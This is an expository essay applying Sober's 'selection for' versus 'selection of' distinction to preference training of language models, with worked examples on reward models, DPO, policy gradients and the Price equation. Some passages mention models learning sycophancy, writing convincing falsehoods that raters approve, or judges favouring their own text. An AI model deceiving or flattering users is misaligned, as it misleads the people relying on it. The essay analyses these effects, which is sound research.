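# Selection for and selection of traits in reinforcement learning from human feedback

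## The distinction, and how human feedback trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements. The model writes several responses to one request, people say which they prefer, and training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the preferred ones. RLHF became the standard way of turning a text predictor into an assistant around the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. It can change many things about a model at once, such as its tone, its layout, its readiness to agree with the user and the length of its answers.

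Suppose that a model writes longer answers after such training than it did before. The raters, meaning the paid annotators or users whose judgements went into the training, may have favoured length itself. Or they may have cared only whether an answer was complete and correct, and the complete and correct answers they saw happened to be the long ones. In either case, long answers won more often and the model learned to write longer ones. But padding an answer with empty sentences would help it win more comparisons only if raters favoured length itself.

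The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew the general distinction behind this question in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, applying it to the traits of organisms. In his terms, there was selection *of* long answers on both accounts, but they differ on whether there was selection *for* length.

### Sober's toy, and what hearts are for

Sober explained the distinction with a toy, and returned to the example in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010). The toy contains a stack of disks and balls of three colours. The red balls are the largest, the yellow ones are smaller and the green ones are the smallest, so you can always tell a ball's size from its colour. The top disk has large holes, and each disk below has smaller holes than the one above it. Someone turns the toy upside down and shakes it until all the balls lie at one end, then sets it upright and shakes it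 again. The red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones fall to the bottom.

The balls that reached the bottom were the small ones, which were also the green ones, but they got there only because of their size. A small ball painted red would have fallen just as far, and a large ball painted green would have stuck at the top. So there was selection of both small balls and green balls, but selection for smallness only.

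In the toy example, somebody has to say what counts as success. Sober stipulates that "the name of the game" is reaching the bottom, which makes smallness the winning trait. If he had stipulated that the balls should stay at the top, there would be selection for being large. Either way, the trait that matters is size, not colour. Where a ball ends up depends on how its size compares with the size of the holes, so it can't be explained by the ball alone. Sober makes the same point about organisms, which do well or badly only in relation to an environment. Similarly, a response to a prompt wins or loses with a particular rater, against a particular rival.

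Sober's second example comes from his opponents, Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, whose book *What Darwin Got Wrong* attacked the theory of natural selection. In the example, some organisms in a population have hearts, which pump blood and make a thumping noise. The others neither pump blood nor make the noise. Some generations later, natural selection has left every organism with a heart. The organisms that pumped blood survived and reproduced better on average than the rest, and so did the organisms that thumped, since they were the same organisms. But they did better because they pumped blood, and the noise was a side effect.

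Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argued that if exactly the same organisms have two such traits, there is no fact about which one natural selection selects for. Sober replied that there is such a fact, that it is causal, and that experiments can reveal it. For example, an experimenter could stop a heart from pumping but let it go on thumping, then muffle the sound but leave the pumping alone, and see how the organism fares in each case. Geneticists do much the same when they disable two genes that always occur together, first one at a time and then both at once.

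### The two definitions

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines both terms. There is selection *of* a trait when the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, where fitness is an organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing. There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Selection of a trait is therefore a statistical notion, while selection for a trait is, in Sober's words, "a causal concept". The 2010 paper defines only selection for, also in terms of a trait causing greater reproductive success, and ties the claim to a particular population. Its definition therefore allows for a trait that helps its bearers in one population but does nothing for them in another, where the alternatives differ.

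A substitution test shows the difference. Suppose all the small balls, and only those, are green. If it is true that there was selection of the small balls, it is also true that there was selection of the green balls. But if there was selection for smallness, replacing "smallness" with "greenness" makes the statement false. Philosophers call the first kind of statement transparent and the second opaque. Claims about selection for a trait still depend on the facts, because they are claims about what causes what.

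The definitions apply to language models if we treat responses, instead of organisms, as the items and count whatever the training rewards as success. Selection of a trait means that responses with the trait earn more reward on average than responses without it, whatever the reason, while selection for a trait means that having the trait causes responses to earn more reward. It is debatable whether this process should be called selection, since responses leave no offspring in any ordinary sense, but the two definitions require only a population of items and a measure of success.

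An invented example shows how there can be selection of a trait without selection for it. Suppose raters judge a hundred responses, fifty long and fifty short. Forty of the long responses and ten of the short ones are accurate, and the raters approve of all the accurate responses and no others. Long responses then win approval 80 per cent of the time and short ones 20 per cent, although length does not influence any rater. Now suppose the raters find length slightly tiresome and approve of only nine in ten long accurate responses. The approval rate for long responses drops to 72 per cent, which is still far above 20, so there is still selection of long responses even though length itself makes approval less likely. Sober notes the corresponding point in biology, that correlations between traits affect whether a trait favoured by selection will spread.

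### How one trait carries another

Biologists already knew all this, and Sober complains that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini wrote as if they didn't. Population genetics has standard terms for the ways a trait can spread without contributing to success. In pleiotropy, a single gene has two effects. If one is useful and the other is neutral or even harmful, selection for the useful one can make both more common. In genetic linkage, two genes lie close together on a chromosome, so offspring usually inherit both or neither, and selection for one also makes the other more common. Biologists call this genetic hitchhiking. The term extends easily to any trait that spreads only because it is correlated with a trait that is selected for.

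The correlation breaks more easily when it comes from linked genes than when it comes from a single gene with two effects. Linked genes can separate because chromosomes exchange segments during sexual reproduction, and over enough generations even genes that are close together separate. The two effects of a single gene stay together unless something changes the gene or how it works.

Texts have ties of both sorts, at least by loose analogy. A complete explanation needs some length, and nobody can cut that length without making the explanation incomplete. But a cheerful opening sentence might accompany accurate answers only because the same model tends to write both, and an editor could delete it without making the answers less accurate. To see where such ties could matter, we need to know how a person's choice leads to a change in the model.

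### From two responses to a changed model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Given a prompt, it therefore defines a probability for every response it might write, and researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. Before preference training, developers train the model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and then usually train it on examples of instructions with good answers. The resulting model is the base policy, from which preference training starts.

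Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the classic procedure as three steps: this initial instruction training, fitting a reward model to human preferences, and optimising the policy against that reward model. The usual reference point is OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final optimisation. This is little compared with the text a model is trained on beforehand.

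**Sampling.** Developers start with a prompt and two or more responses to it, which they usually sample from the base policy or a closely related model. In the book's chapter on preference data, Lambert explains that they do this because models differ in writing style, and comparisons work best in training when they concern texts like those the model itself produces. In Sober's terms, the base policy supplies the population. Raters can choose only among the variants it produces, and any correlations among its responses, such as between length and accuracy, are also present among the candidates.

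**Comparison.** A rater reads the responses and says which is better. In an early interface from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the rater conversed with the model and picked one of two replies at each turn. Many projects ask how strongly the rater prefers a response, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale with no tie. Even then, reward model training commonly uses only which response the rater preferred, not by how much. Consumer products also collect judgements, by showing users two answers side by side or offering thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

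Paid raters work from long written instructions about what to look for, but the binary record doesn't show what they actually looked for. The record is also purely relative. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, in which case the rater has picked the less bad one. A comparison therefore shows that the rater chose one whole text over another, but not which of the dozens of differences between them led to the choice.

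**Fitting the reward model.** Nobody can ask a person about each of the millions of responses that a model writes in training. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The most common design, according to the reward-modelling chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians had devised decades earlier for ranking competitors by the results of their pairwise contests. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

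P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Dividing through by the numerator gives an equivalent form:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability is one half. A lead of one point makes it about 73 per cent, two points 88 per cent and three points 95 per cent. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would change no prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

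Fitting means adjusting the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each recorded pair, training computes the probability that the formula gives to the actual winner and takes its negative logarithm as the penalty. It then changes the network's weights to lower the average penalty over all pairs. The more confident a wrong prediction is, the larger its penalty. The formula has no terms for accuracy, helpfulness or length, so the network learns whatever features of the text separate winners from losers.

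**Updating the policy.** The policy writes responses to new prompts, and the reward model scores them in place of the raters. A reinforcement learning algorithm then raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. Each response gets a single score, so the sentence containing the right answer is not scored separately from the pleasantries before it.

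Left to itself, this process would drive the policy towards whatever strange text happened to receive the highest score. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the base policy. If π is the policy in training and π₀ the base policy, the quantity to maximise is

average reward under π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The number β is the tilt strength: the larger it is, the weaker the penalty and the further training shifts probability towards high-scoring responses. (Most technical papers use the letter β for the penalty itself, which is the inverse of the quantity here.) The problem has an exact solution, in which each response receives the probability

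π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Take two responses that the base policy writes equally often, and let one score a point higher than the other. With β equal to 1, the better-scoring one ends up about 2.7 times as probable as its rival, and with β equal to 2, about 7.4 times. A response to which the base policy gave no probability at all gets none afterwards either, however well it would have scored.

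Actual training only approximates this solution. The formula treats each response as if its probability could be adjusted independently. But a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of countless others, many of which no rater or reward model ever judged.

A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, does not use a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above to express the reward of a response as 1/β times the logarithm of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x), plus a term that is the same for all responses to the prompt. That shared term cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the recorded comparisons by raising the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The score is still implicit in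 how much more the policy favours a response than the base policy does.

### Human ratings among other signals

In 2022 people supplied nearly all of this feedback. AI feedback, in which a language model compares the responses instead, has since become the default, according to Lambert in *Lecture 7* of the course that goes with the textbook. One obvious reason is cost. He estimates that a human preference costs from one dollar to more than ten per prompt, while a judgement from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. But research he cites found the best results when hard cases went to people and most of the rest to an AI judge, and he says the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

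This is one well-placed researcher's account, and it is difficult to check. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Anyone studying what raters respond to therefore has to rely mostly on public datasets and experiments rather than the comparisons used to train the best-known products.

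The question about length also applies to an AI judge, since we can ask which features of the text caused its choices, just as we can for a person's. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the early debates that human preferences are noisy but have little systematic bias, while synthetic preferences have less noise and more bias. If that is right, an AI judge's bias is more worrying than a human rater's random error, because it pushes every comparison in the same direction. For example, language models acting as judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves, and to that extent there is selection for a trait that nobody asked for.

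Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics a script compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs tests on the code. Leading recipes now combine such training with preference training. For example, the published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, ends with a stage that mixes checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. For checkable problems, unlike in preference training, the criterion of success is written down. If the script checks only the final answer, only correctness causes the reward, but a neat layout may still become more common if correct solutions tend to have it.

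Automatic checks can also produce preference pairs, and one of Lambert's examples contains a hitchhiking trait. The prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A model's response to this prompt becomes the chosen response, and its response to the same prompt without the letter rule becomes the rejected one. The pair is meant to teach obedience to the rule. When Lambert did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, he thought the poem written without the rule was also the worse poem. The pair therefore favours both the letter g and better verse, and the record contains nothing to distinguish the two.

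### Where the question arises

For Sober's toy, we had to stipulate what counts as winning. In RLHF, winning means something different at each of the three stages, so we have to ask the question about length separately for each one.

At the rating stage, a response succeeds if the rater chooses it. Whether there was selection for length at this stage depends on whether the rater would have chosen differently if the same content had come in fewer words.

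When a reward model scores responses, a response succeeds by getting a high score. The reward model learned from the raters' choices, but it may give high scores for traits that didn't influence the raters. For example, if accurate answers in the data were usually long, a reward model that favors length will predict many of the choices correctly, even if no rater considered length.

In the policy, success means becoming more probable. Training changes the model's weights, and with them its tendencies to respond in certain ways, even in situations that never came up in training. A model that has grown wordier may have acquired a habit of writing at length, or a habit of explaining fully, which takes many words. The two habits could look exactly alike on the training prompts.

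## Whether preference training is a selection process

To call preference training a selection process, we have to say what varies, what counts as success, and how anything carries over from one round to the next. The reward model's score measures success during training. What varies and how it carries over depend on what we think is being selected. The three plausible candidates are the model's responses, its parameter settings, and its dispositions.

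### Responses, parameters and dispositions

If responses are the items being selected, the population is every response the current policy might give to a prompt, weighted by its probability. Sober's definitions then apply unchanged. Inheritance is harder to find because responses have no offspring. After an update, the model writes new responses, which resemble the successful ones only because the weights have changed.

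A network's weights are the numbers that determine what it writes. Standard training has only one setting of these numbers at a time, and it calculates from sampled responses how to adjust that setting, without building alternatives and comparing them. If we thought of training as a choice among complete settings, the population would therefore consist almost entirely of models that never existed. Thinking this way also encourages people to infer wrongly that training will produce a model because that model would earn high reward. A series of small improvements may never lead to an excellent setting if all the settings near it score badly.

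The third candidate is dispositions. A model has many dispositions, and some compete with each other. For example, it may sometimes tend to answer a question with a full explanation and sometimes with a single line. A disposition succeeds if training strengthens it, and it persists in the model's weights. There is selection of dispositions that produce long answers if training strengthens them more on average than competing ones, for whatever reason. There is selection for producing long answers if training strengthens dispositions because they produce long answers. Dispositions are hard to count because nobody has a list of the ones a model has, and the same behaviour fits many descriptions.

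Different candidates can count as the unit of selection for different purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates four questions that biologists and philosophers often combine when they ask what the unit of selection is. In preference training, the reward model scores responses, but it is dispositions that persist, and a disposition can succeed only through the responses it produces.

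### What an update strengthens

The basic method for turning scores into changed weights is the policy gradient. The average reward for a prompt is the sum, over all possible responses, of π(y | x) × r(x, y). Its gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that average fastest. The scores don't depend on the policy's weights, so only the probabilities change, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. It follows that

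gradient of average reward = average over responses y of [ r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where the responses come from the current policy. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes response y more probable. Each sampled response therefore pushes the weights towards making itself more probable, and its score determines how hard it pushes.

If all scores were positive, each update would favour the response it was based on, even a bad one, though less strongly than a good one. Developers therefore usually subtract the expected score, so that updates make responses scoring below it less likely. This subtraction doesn't change the average update because probabilities must add up to one, which means that the updates would average to zero if every response had the same score.

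A model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

In the simplest version of the method, one score multiplies the whole sum. Suppose a response to an arithmetic question gives the right number and scores better than expected. The update makes the right number more likely, but it also makes the greeting, the commas and the choice of "large" over "big" more likely. (Common algorithms also train a network to predict the final score from a half-written response, which lets them divide the credit more finely, as far as the predictions are accurate.)

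Tokens within one response succeed or fail together, like genes on a chromosome that never exchanges segments with another. But the model writes many responses, and the same right number appears in them with different words around it, which separates the number from those words.

### What chance leaves behind

Suppose the model gets half its answers right, scoring one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, and that training subtracts the expected score of one half. Each response also contains either "big" or "large", with equal probability and no effect on the score. Training pushes the model towards "large" when a right answer contains "large" or a wrong answer contains "big", and towards "big" in the other two cases. These pushes are the same size, so over a hundred responses they mostly cancel, typically leaving a surplus of about ten in one direction. But all hundred responses push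 the model towards right answers, because the wrong ones push it away from wrong answers. With ten thousand responses, the surplus is typically about a hundred, compared with ten thousand pushes towards right answers.

The surplus corresponds to drift in biology, which is a change in how common a trait is due to chance rather than any difference in prospects. Drift is stronger in small populations, and the number of sampled responses here corresponds to population size. A model could come to use "large" more often even if neither raters nor the reward model favoured the word or anything lastingly correlated with it. The penalty for departing from the base policy tends to reverse such changes, whereas natural populations have no comparable pull towards their starting point.

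More sampling also averages out the training updates to some tokens that are reliably correlated with success. Suppose the model gives its answer first and then sometimes adds "Hope that helps!", which it does after 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Only the answer affects the score, so the score is settled before the model reaches the phrase. Right answers score the same with or without the phrase, so their updates to the probability of adding it cancel on average. The same is true of wrong answers.

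The phrase still becomes more common. If training raises the share of right answers from 50 to 90 per cent, the share of responses with the phrase rises from 50 to 74 per cent, because right answers usually include it. This is much like what geneticists call hitchhiking. The model is no more likely than before to add the phrase to any given answer.

A phrase at the start of a response is different because it can affect what follows. A model that begins with "Let's check each step" may reason more carefully afterward. Deleting that sentence from the finished response might not change any rater's judgment, but training strengthens it because writing it first makes a good response more likely. Whether there was selection for the opening depends on whether we imagine removing it with the rest of the text held fixed or with only the prompt held fixed.

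These calculations treat each decision as separately adjustable, but the decisions share weights, so a change that makes right answers more likely may also make the closing phrase more likely after every kind of answer. This effect is closer to pleiotropy than to linkage, and extra sampling can't remove it.

### Learning as a kind of selection

Some AI alignment researchers think reinforcement learning is best compared to a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do. They say the common comparison to a dog that sits because it wants a biscuit misdescribes the mechanism. In the basic algorithm, only the training procedure uses the reward, and the model does not receive it as an input.

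If we compare preference training to rewarding an animal with biscuits, we will think that a model deceives raters because it wants their approval. The comparison with breeding gives a different explanation, in which training strengthens the tendency to write convincing falsehoods if raters approve of them, whether or not the model has any aim. A model could also come to pursue approval, or something that usually goes with it, but training would first have to produce that aim.

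This is a good argument against assuming that reward must be a model's goal, but preference training still looks more like a dog's learning than like dog breeding. A biscuit given as a reward doesn't reach the dog's brain either. Its taste sets off changes in the brain that make sitting more likely, and these changes happen within one dog's lifetime. Preference training also changes a single network repeatedly. If it is selection, that is because learning by trial and error is a kind of selection.

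Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, tried to state what evolution, the immune system's reaction to foreign substances and operant learning (learning from the consequences of one's behaviour) have in common. In their account, selection requires variation, replication and interaction with the environment. Replication must alternate with interaction, so that the interaction affects which changes get passed on. They admit that it is hard to make such an account general enough without making it empty.

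Much of this fits the standard procedure. The policy produces varied responses, the reward model scores them, and the updated policy produces more. Direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of recorded comparisons fits less well, because the new policy's responses are never judged. In both cases replication is the harder requirement to meet, because training doesn't copy a successful response. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* lists recurrence among the elements of an evolutionary process, and a kind of response can recur. The same work holds that a change in behaviour counts as selection only if we see it as a change in the make-up of a population of behaviours. A policy is easy to see this way, since it is a set of possible responses in certain proportions.

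The philosopher of science Justin Garson drops the copying requirement. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) argues that a biological trait has a function if its activity helped it last longer or more effectively than an alternative in the same population. Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, don't reproduce, but some persist while others disappear. He suggests that trial-and-error learning, too, is arguably best described as retaining one behavioural disposition over another. *Functions and Populations* (Garson, 2024) gives the example of an infant who learns that an especially piercing cry is more likely to bring its father.

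One objection is that this makes selection too easy to find. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet nobody thinks their hardness has a function. Garson replies that the rocks aren't a population, because one rock's survival doesn't affect another's. As evidence that neural connections do compete, he cites experiments on kittens. If one eye is covered from birth, most cells in the visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. If both eyes are covered, the cells still respond normally to both. So disuse alone can't explain the loss, and the connections from the open eye must be driving out those from the covered eye.

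By this standard, the possible responses to a prompt form a population. Their probabilities add up to one, so whatever probability one response gains, the others lose. Rival dispositions compete in the same way when they would lead to different responses in the same situation. However, this gives the selection view only limited support, because Garson takes no position on whether such processes are *natural* selection and asks only whether they can give things functions.

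### How far the analogy with evolution holds

Training differs from evolution in that a single model changes and nothing reproduces. This is one objection to calling training a selection process, but it doesn't affect the distinction between selection for and selection of. The balls in Sober's toy don't reproduce either, and there is still selection for smallness and not for greenness.

Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, considers the toy flawed because nothing in it reproduces. The toy works as a filter, and he argues that natural selection often doesn't. If ten healthy birds arrive on an island with plenty of food, and one pair can digest food twice as fast as the others, that pair has more time to breed. Every bird has young for many generations, so nothing is filtered out, but the genes of the fast-digesting pair still spread faster than the rest.

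Luque proposes a computer game in place of the toy. It begins with one blue ball and one red ball of the same size. In each generation, a blue ball makes two copies of itself and a red ball makes one. After seven generations there are 547 blue balls and 53 red ones, although no ball has disappeared. He concludes that there was selection for being blue and not for size. This is a weak test because all the balls are the same size, but a second version is better. In that version, the red balls are also smaller, both colours copy themselves at the same rate, and only small balls fit through the gaps in a wall. The red balls take over because of their size.

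The filter critique therefore changes how we picture selection but doesn't affect the distinction between selection for and selection of. It also fits preference training, which mostly amplifies, making some responses more probable and others less so without eliminating any. A filter better describes a different technique, in which the model writes several responses and the reward model is used to keep only the best.

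Filtering alone also does not easily explain how training can produce responses that the base policy almost never gave. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a billion and scores ten points higher than all the others, which score the same. With a tilt strength of 2, the exact solution from the previous section multiplies its odds by about 485 million, raising its probability to roughly one in three. In practice, such a rare response would probably never appear in the samples. But if it combines three unusual steps, each with a probability of one in a thousand and each rewarded by itself, training can make the steps common one after another, until the combination is no longer rare.

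Evolution also produces novelties. Luque describes a laboratory experiment with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, begun in 1988 and continued for more than 50,000 generations. One population became able to feed on citrate, which this species normally can't use. The change depended on several earlier mutations, which, according to Luque, selection had preserved. So the production of novelties doesn't count against the analogy. But it complicates claims about what there was selection for, because the competing responses change during training. Length may help a response when its rivals are too brief, but stop helping once they are all long.

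A more serious difference is that training uses information that natural selection lacks. The policy gradient gives a direction of change for every weight, whereas an organism's death doesn't determine which of its genes should change, or how. Weight updates are therefore unlike blind mutations, which is another reason not to infer what training will produce from what would score well.

But the extra information is about how the network produced the response, not why the response scored well, because the score enters the calculation as a single number. If a long and accurate response scores highly, following the gradient makes that response more probable, but the calculation doesn't show whether the high score was due to length or accuracy. It therefore leaves open whether there was selection for each trait or only selection of it.

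### Two meanings of selection

The philosopher of biology Tim Lewens (2010) raises a problem with the idea of selection itself. In *The natures of selection*, he argues that Sober sometimes identifies selection with variation in fitness and sometimes with selection for properties, and that the two don't always occur together.

There can be selection for a trait without variation in fitness. Sober's 1984 book gives an example, which Jeler defends at length in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*. A population contains two types of organism, one more vulnerable to disease and the other to predators, and the risks balance so exactly that both types have the same overall chance of survival. Fitness does not vary, but there is selection for resistance to disease and for the ability to escape predators. The same could happen with ratings. If raters like detail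 and dislike length, and detailed answers are long, the two effects could cancel. Detailed answers would then win no more often than others, although there was selection for detail.

This ambiguity would be a serious problem if we used one word for both a causal claim and a claim about averages. As long as we keep the two definitions separate, the example only confirms that one claim can be true when the other is false.

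Jeler also describes a harder case for the definition of selection for. Males of a species of water boatman, an aquatic insect, have a broad claw-like segment on their front legs. In laboratory experiments, a large segment put males at a disadvantage in competition with other males, but females preferred it. If the two effects balanced, enlarging the segment would make no overall difference to mating success, even though it affected both competition and female choice. Jeler proposes counting a trait as a cause if it contributes to success by at least one route. Raters could produce the same situation. If half of them prefer a blunt tone and the other half dislike it equally, its average effect is zero, even though tone affects their choices. A claim about selection for bluntness therefore has to specify which raters it concerns.

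Lewens goes further and argues that there is no good principled way to decide which features of a population contribute to fitness. If he is right, every account of selection is arbitrary somewhere. This is less of a worry when a reward model scores responses, because developers have settled what counts as success, but it isn't so clear with human raters. If raters favoured whichever response appeared on the left of the screen, we could treat position as part of what made the response succeed, or as luck. The choice affects how much of the outcome we attribute to selection rather than drift, but not whether accuracy or length caused anyone's preference.

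Lewens also argues that selection and drift don't separate as Sober hoped, using cases of selection against variance in offspring number, where success depends on how much the number varies as well as on its average. Variance matters in preference training too, but there, when average rewards are equal, higher variance helps a trait spread. Suppose the base policy uses two styles equally often. Responses in the first style always score one point, while those in the second score zero or two, equally often. The averages are the same, so there is no selection of either style under the definition based on average reward. But the exact solution weights each response by exp(β r). With β equal to 1, the average weight is about 2.7 for the steady style and 4.2 for the variable one, so the variable style ends up about one and a half times as common. Average reward therefore doesn't settle which traits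 spread, and a claim that there was selection of a trait must specify whether success means a high score or a gain in probability.

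## Measuring the two kinds of selection

If we define a response's success as its gain in probability, we can calculate exactly how much an idealised round of training increases the frequency of any trait. It is harder to find out how much of that increase the trait itself caused. An example simple enough to work by hand shows both.

As in the invented example in the first section, the base policy responds to a single prompt with accurate long responses 40 per cent of the time, accurate short ones 10 per cent, inaccurate long ones 10 per cent and inaccurate short ones 40 per cent. Half of all responses are accurate and half are long, and the two traits tend to occur together. The reward is 1 for an accurate response and 0 for an inaccurate one, whatever its length, and the tilt strength β is 1.

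### How much a trait spreads

The exact solution to the training problem multiplies each response's base probability by exp(β r), then rescales the results to add up to one. Here an accurate response gets a weight of e, or about 2.718, and an inaccurate one gets a weight of 1. The average weight under the base policy is the normaliser, Z = 0.5 × 2.718 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.859. Dividing each weighted probability by Z gives the new probabilities.

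| Response | Before | Weight | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, long | 0.40 | 2.718 | 0.585 |
| Accurate, short | 0.10 | 2.718 | 0.146 |
| Inaccurate, long | 0.10 | 1 | 0.054 |
| Inaccurate, short | 0.40 | 1 | 0.215 |

Accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.731. Length also rises, from 0.50 to 0.639, although it is not rewarded. There is selection of both traits, but selection for accuracy only.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule for such changes. Let g be 1 for responses with a trait and 0 for the rest, so that the average of g is the trait's frequency. Their first theorem is that, for any one prompt,

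change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(β r)) / Z

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to be high together. Here we calculate it over the base policy's responses.

The proof starts from the average of g after training, which is the base policy's average of g × exp(β r), divided by Z. Subtracting the base policy's average of g and putting everything over Z gives a fraction whose numerator is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which is the covariance of g and exp(β r). For length, the average of the product is 0.4 × 2.7183 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1873, and the product of the averages is 0.5 × 1.8591 = 0.9296. The difference is 0.2577, and dividing it by Z gives 0.139, the rise in the table.

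Shapira and colleagues wanted to explain sycophancy, so their g marks responses that agree with a user's false belief. But the algebra holds for any trait, including graded ones such as word count.

For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the rule has a more intuitive form:

change in frequency = p (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the trait's frequency under the base policy, m₁ is the average weight of responses that have the trait, and m₀ is the average weight of those that lack it. The trait spreads exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀, which is the definition of selection of a trait with success measured in probability. Long responses have an average weight of 2.375 and short ones 1.344, so long responses become more common.

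The factor p (1 − p) measures how much the base policy varies. It is largest when half the responses have the trait, and falls to zero when all or none do. The same reward would raise accuracy only from 99 to 99.6 per cent, or from 1 to 2.7 per cent. A trait can therefore remain about as common during training even though the reward strongly favours it. Shapira and colleagues point out that if the base policy is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes, there is almost no sycophancy to amplify.

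The rule applies to one prompt at a time, so one should calculate the change for each prompt and then average the changes. Pooling the prompts first can give the wrong result. Suppose programming questions get long answers, history questions get short ones, and the reward model gives every programming answer a higher score. Length and reward will covary across the whole dataset, but training on those rewards won't make any answer longer, because each answer competes only with other answers to the same question.

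### Weak and strong optimisation

When β is small, exp(β r) is close to 1 + β r and Z is close to 1, so the rule becomes

change in the average of g ≈ β × Cov(g, r)

In the example, length has a covariance of 0.15 with reward. When β is 0.1, the approximation predicts a rise of 0.015, which is correct to three decimal places. When β is 1, it predicts 0.15, but the true figure is 0.139. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the sign of the covariance depends only on whether responses with the trait or those without it have the higher average reward. Under weak optimisation, the direction of change is therefore the same whether we count success as a high score or as a gain in probability.

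Under strong optimisation, a trait can become more common even if responses with it score lower on average. Suppose half the responses to a prompt contain a joke. Nine in ten jokes fall flat and score 0, the tenth scores 3, and every response without a joke scores 0.5. Joking responses then average 0.3, less than the others. Under weak optimisation (β = 0.1), their share falls from 0.50 to 0.496. Under strong optimisation (β = 1), it rises to 0.638 because the few successful jokes are weighted so heavily. Shapira and colleagues warn of the same reversal for agreement with the user, where rare but very highly rewarded responses can outweigh a lower average.

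Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy at all. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The corresponding theorem is

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the proportion of the base policy's responses that score no higher than the one in question. Only a response's rank matters here, so doubling every reward would change nothing. As N grows, the formula gives more and more weight to the top of the ranking, much as a larger β does.

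The proof assumes that responses never tie for the highest score, but in our example all accurate responses tie. If we apply the formula with four draws, it predicts that accuracy will rise by 0.875 from 0.50, which is impossible. Breaking ties at random gives the correct answer. All four draws are inaccurate one time in sixteen, so accuracy rises to 0.938 and length to 0.763. Length can never exceed 0.80, however large N or β becomes, because only 80% of accurate responses are long.

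The best-of-N theorem describes an actual sampling procedure, but the theorem about training describes an idealized process in which the probability of each response can be adjusted separately, the reward is fixed, and the optimum is reached. Shapira and colleagues say that the usual algorithms approximate this process when run near convergence on a sufficiently flexible network. They also say that limited model capacity, limited computing power and the exploitation of flaws in the reward could change the predicted effects. They tested the predicted direction of change with best-of-N sampling, and it held.

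In the example, reweighting by accuracy alone leaves the proportion of accurate responses that are long at 0.80. A change in this proportion after real training would be one sign of a departure from the ideal. If it rose to 0.90, then either length itself had been rewarded, or the network's shared weights or chance had made the model wordier.

### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists will recognise the covariance theorem. In 1970 George Price published an equation for the change in any measurable trait between a population and its descendants. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives the common form:

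w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the value of the trait, Δz̄ is the change in its average, w is fitness and w̄ is average fitness. The covariance term is the part of the change that comes from some types contributing more descendants than others. The last term, an average weighted by fitness, covers everything else, such as differences between offspring and their parents.

The theorem follows from this equation when the types are responses and their fitness is exp(β r). Average fitness is then Z. Reweighting changes how common a response is but not the response itself, so Δz is zero for every response and the last term disappears. Dividing by Z gives the theorem. *The Price equation program* (2018) describes the equivalent case in biology, in which individuals have or lack a trait and never change type, and the change in the trait's frequency equals its covariance with relative fitness.

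Critics of the Price equation call it a tautology. Frank reports that one group compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is a mathematical identity, but thinks that writing a quantity in another form can be useful, as it is elsewhere in mathematics.

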